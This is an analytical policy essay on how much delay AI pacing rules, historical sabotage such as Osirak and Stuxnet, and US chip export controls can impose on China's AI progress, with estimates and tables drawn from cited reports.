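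In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
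|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the top row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because other research would continue. The United States could probably take any of these measures and still be ahead, even if China did not slow down at all, but none of them would gain close to a year or two.

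Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He wants to pause AI research and development now and try hard to negotiate. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that his organisation has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

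### Whose lead pays for the caution

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a company might use a lead. Before the company rewrote it in February 2026, the policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait for as long as safety requires, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risks, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace all of the company's researchers, or to double the pace of AI progress.

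Anthropic reasons that if only one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. When neither of its promises applies, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

The competitors in this policy include American companies, and OpenAI matched some of Mythos Preview's results within weeks. A longer lead over China would therefore not be enough to trigger the promise that depends on Anthropic being ahead. OpenAI's safety framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run more tests. It then released the model, Astra, although testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. A national lead would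 produce much caution only if an agreement or a law slowed all American companies together.

### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

Anthropic argues that a close race with China makes companies rush releases and makes governments reluctant to regulate, so a larger lead would make caution easier. It also says Chinese developers have been less careful. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

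*Against racing to AGI* replies that trying to get ahead makes rivals more likely to race. It also points out that if AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Better models may help with technical safety research, but they do much less to speed up legislation or diplomacy.

The paper illustrates the choice with numbers that are meant only to rank the outcomes. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so restraint is better only if it makes the rival less likely to race. If the numbers are taken literally, restraint must lower that likelihood by more than 33 percentage points.

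There is little evidence on whether the effect is that large. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers. That suggests an American slowdown may not reassure Beijing if it comes with tighter controls.

On the American side, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six RAND exercises in which participants learned of a $200 billion Chinese project to build AGI within a year. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those most worried about safety were more willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Officials who believe a lead is valuable may therefore favour speed, even though having a lead would make it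 easier to be cautious.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence of dangerous AI behaviour with Beijing might therefore do more to bring about a slowdown than further chip controls.

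Amodei concedes that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing prompts others to race.

The value of extra lead time depends heavily on how the leader gains it. Suppose dangerous AI is 36 months away. The leader could gain six months on its rival by working so fast that dangerous AI comes 12 months sooner. If it then spends those six months on safety, dangerous AI arrives after 30 months instead of 36. If the leader gains the same six months by slowing its rival, it can hold off on building dangerous AI until month 42. Chip controls and better security therefore allow more caution than faster development does, unless they provoke the rival into working much harder.

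### Osirak and Stuxnet

A delay is hard to estimate even afterwards, as attacks on nuclear programmes show. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. If Iraq would otherwise have succeeded, the raid delayed its bomb by many years. But the reactor was poorly suited to producing bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors might well have noticed an attempt, so the raid may have prevented very little.

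In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack also triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq had to take a slower, more difficult technical route and managed the programme badly, but within a decade it was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who left the country, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid, though some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable.

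A rival can cancel a delay by increasing its effort. Suppose it needs ten more years at its present level of effort, and an attack adds four years of work. If the rival then works 40% harder, it still finishes in ten years. If it doubles its effort, it finishes in seven. In practice, extra money and staff rarely speed up research in proportion, as Iraq's experience suggests. Chip controls destroy nothing, but they could similarly lead China to spend more on making its own chips.

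Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Losing one machine in nine for a year would reduce output by about six weeks' worth, or more if many of the others were idle. Yet David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. If that is right, Stuxnet must also have slowed the plant's expansion or made its engineers spend a great deal of time looking for the fault.

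Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence of serious damage from Stuxnet was inconclusive and that it might even have benefited Iran. Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing after the attack. The higher estimates of the delay compare Iran's actual progress with a faster expansion that might never have happened, so even good inspection data cannot settle the dispute.

The value of each delay also depended on what happened during it. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme before it produced a bomb. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, and if Stuxnet gave the negotiators more time, even a delay of a few months may have been useful.

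## How much delay chip export controls have bought

American export controls on AI chips are the main attempt so far to delay a rival in AI. Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, but the controls may not have caused most of that lag. Nobody can observe when Chinese companies would have built the same models if they could have bought any chips they wanted, so every estimate of the delay caused by the controls depends on assumptions.

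### The rules from 2018 to 2026

The policy began in 2018, when the United States started pressing the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) chipmaking machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Only ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that SMIC would otherwise have received its first EUV machine in 2019, and probably many more since.

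The first rules aimed at AI followed on 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on selling China chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, and the machines to make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on both |
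| December 2024 | Controls on more machines and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the US government never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

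The January 2026 rule still restricts H200 sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to show that American customers will not wait longer for their own chips, and requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of the chips. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested.

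In July a Commerce official told Congress that exports of these chips to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the three months to 25 October. In November it stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

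Congress may soon go further. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the MATCH Act would restrict older chipmaking machines.

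### Buying, making and renting

A ban on chips limits the number of chips Chinese companies can own, while a ban on chipmaking machines keeps China dependent on foreign chips for longer by limiting how many it can make itself. Rules on remote access stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they aren't allowed to buy.

Until November 2026, renting remote access to AI chips seemed legal. The Commerce Department had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the department now claims its 2023 rule had prohibited such rentals all along. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*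 (2026), by Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, calls the department's claims about past arrangements contestable.

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) calculates that this limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4. Those chips were older and slower, but 750 modern ones would still be far too few to train it. Without a licence, a data centre could rent a Chinese company enough computing power to run a modest service, but not enough to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a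 licence.

### How long the effect takes

Companies can keep using chips they bought before a ban, so stockpiles delay its effect, but not for long at the frontier. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the computing power needed for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a stockpile just large enough for a frontier run today would supply about 24% of the computing power needed for one next year, and 6% the year after. Better algorithms can offset part of the shortfall.

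Companies also need time to turn new chips into new models. If a company needs 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to train and refine a model, losing access to new chips affects its models one to two and a half years later. A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer because it first has to reduce the supply of chips. Limits on renting chips can work sooner because the customer loses computing power as soon as the contract ends.

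The Chinese lag measured in 2026 therefore mostly reflects the chips that companies could get in 2024 and 2025, under the rules then in force. It cannot be used to judge the November rule, and H200s that arrived in the autumn will mainly affect models released in 2027 and 2028.

### The effect on Chinese chipmaking

The evidence that the controls worked is strongest for chipmaking. Miller thinks that if SMIC had obtained EUV machines and the state investment they would have attracted, it would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. Instead, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was expected to produce only 200,000 of them in 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress. By comparison, China legally imported about a million weaker Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market in 2024.

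McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans and multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it might make. The table gives his high case for Huawei, which assumes twice the highest public estimate of its 2025 output.

| Year | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 0.8 million | 5% |
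| 2026 | 6.75 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its output grows faster, because Nvidia's chips improve much more. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025, and McGuire expects it to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. In his median case, with half as many Huawei chips, Huawei's share falls from under 3% to 1% by 2027.

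These forecasts compare Huawei with everything Nvidia sells worldwide, so they do not mean that China has 2% of America's compute. Chinese companies also use imported, smuggled and rented chips, and chips from other Chinese designers, which is why estimates of America's advantage in compute range from five to 16 times.

Later reporting supports McGuire's view that SMIC has reached a limit. SMIC now makes Huawei's newer Ascend 950 with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC therefore has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. An analyst at the broker Bernstein says Chinese manufacturers cannot shrink their circuits any further with their current tools. They can still make more chips, though,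 because they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

The controls on high-bandwidth memory that the United States imposed in December 2024 may have had an effect within a year. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips, because it was short of this memory.

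### The effect on Chinese models

Miller concluded in July 2025 that the chip controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in the quality of Chinese models. He relied on benchmarks on which American and Chinese models scored almost the same. Easy tests can hide a gap of several months, so his evidence is better for ruling out a delay of years than a delay of months.

Chinese executives say the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek also named compute as its main constraint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Wang Qi of Tencent Cloud warned that shortages could slow adoption by making AI scarcer or more expensive to run. Executives who want more chips have a reason to complain, so their statements are weaker evidence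 than DeepSeek's decision to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand.

Media reports that as many as 80% of China's AI chips may be idle seem to contradict this. Both can be true if the idle chips are in badly managed data centres, many owned by state companies, that cannot run models reliably. Miller suggests, on evidence he considers weak, that the controls may even have caused some of this waste by convincing officials that chips were important and leading state companies to buy chips they did not need.

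### Estimating the delay in months

American companies would probably have had more compute than Chinese ones even without export controls, so neither the measured lead nor the 13 months that the Institute for Progress derives from America's compute advantage is a measure of the delay the controls caused.

McGuire calculates, using a method others can check, that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, a gain of two to three years. This is a delay in chip supply, and the delay in models would be much shorter. By his figures, the H200s would equal about 9% of Nvidia's output that year and Huawei's chips would equal 4%, so the H200s would roughly triple China's new supply. If each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months of progress, as the Institute for Progress estimates, tripling China's compute is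 worth about five months.

The same rate can be used to estimate roughly how much the controls as a whole have delayed Chinese models. Before the controls began, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If China had kept that share of AI chips and the United States had bought the rest, America would have had three to four times as much compute as China. If Chinese cloud companies had instead spent only what they do now on data centres, about a seventh of what American ones spend, the American advantage would have been about sevenfold. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get chips, which makes the lower ratio more likely, but they also have less revenue.

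| American advantage in compute with controls | Advantage without controls | Delay caused by the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 3 to 4 times | 6.5 to 8 months |
| 16 times | 7 times | About 4 months |
| 7 times | 3 to 4 times | 3 to 4 months |
| 7 times | 7 times | None |

The longest of these delays, eight months, probably overstates the effect on released models. The measured American lead is about a third to a half shorter than 13 months, probably because of distillation and other copying. If copying shortened the delay from the controls in the same proportion, eight months would fall to between four and five and a half. A delay of a few months seems most likely, though it could be close to zero. It would be longer if SMIC had become as large a producer as Miller thinks.

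The data on Chinese compute are also poor, and the controls may have made them worse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners of these systems became more secretive to avoid American scrutiny, particularly if they had smuggled chips. Its database covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing power.

The controls have probably delayed the wide use of AI more than the development of models. At the Institute for Progress's rate, a country with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had falls only six and a half months further behind in models, but it can run only a quarter as many copies of any given model. The effect is clearest abroad. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owns and operates a large AI data centre outside China. Miller knows of just one announced deal, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted.

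### Smuggling, renting and efficient models

By Miller's count, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over two million chips from TSMC until 2024, ten times what Lutnick expected Huawei to produce in 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that such schemes are hard to stop because the rules depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect when someone diverts it through another country, but provide no means of doing either.

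Chip rental may have been an even larger gap in the controls. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. If that forecast is roughly right, Chinese companies were relying on rented chips worth many times the H200s they bought.

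Chinese developers also learned to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the company's efficient methods as an adaptation to the controls. Abiri cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress for this reason. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too. Greater efficiency helps China do without some chips, but it doesn't show that China would have progressed more slowly if it had more of them.

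Smuggling and renting show that the controls worked less well than they could have, though critics often cite them as proof that the controls failed. Companies would not build elaborate smuggling networks for chips they could easily buy from Nvidia. The controls failed only if Chinese companies would have built the same models just as late with unlimited access to chips. The idle data centres are some evidence that they would have, but DeepSeek's shortages are evidence against it. If the controls did delay Chinese companies despite smuggling and renting, closing those gaps should lengthen the delay.

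Since 2026, Beijing has been keeping out chips that Washington approved. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to leave most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. McGuire argued in 2025 that China's refusal of an earlier Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. If so, the tactic has continued into 2026. Some of China's chip shortage that year was therefore its own government's choice rather than an effect of American controls.

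### What the controls cost

American restrictions cost Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025, according to a report that Abiri cites. Nvidia says the November rule will not reduce its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. The controls cost Nvidia little while that shortage lasts, but they will cost more if supply catches up with demand.

Some critics fear that lost sales will also leave American companies with less money for research, but Abiri cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. The risk may be greater for the companies that make chipmaking machines. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share for Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the MATCH Act, which would give allied governments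 eight months to adopt similar restrictions. The act could also raise the prices of goods that use 28-nanometre chips, such as cars and consumer electronics. China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips and needs DUV machines to make more.

Many of the people supplying figures in this debate have a stake in it. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, which would have given American customers first claim on its chips. Jefferies and Bernstein earn money from investors, who care how the rules affect chip companies' shares.

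### Whether the controls will shorten a later lead

The controls could still shorten a later American lead by speeding up Chinese chipmaking. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the controls have worked reasonably well but appear to have made China invest more aggressively in its own chips.

Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. If that share kept growing by a fifth each year, it would reach 100% by about 2034. This projection is crude because selling more of the simpler tools does not mean China can make EUV machines. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls explain only part of the growth. Nobody knows how much sooner the controls will make China self-sufficient.

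Bans on chips and on chipmaking machines may have opposite long-term effects on China's chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese competitors by giving them customers. By that reasoning, the United States could allow chip sales to keep China dependent while still banning sales of the machines. The H200 policy came close to this approach, but the approach works only if China lets its companies buy the chips. Hundreds of thousands of approved H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, and Beijing seems willing to accept slower AI progress now to build up its own chipmakers. Loosening the American controls might therefore do little to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.
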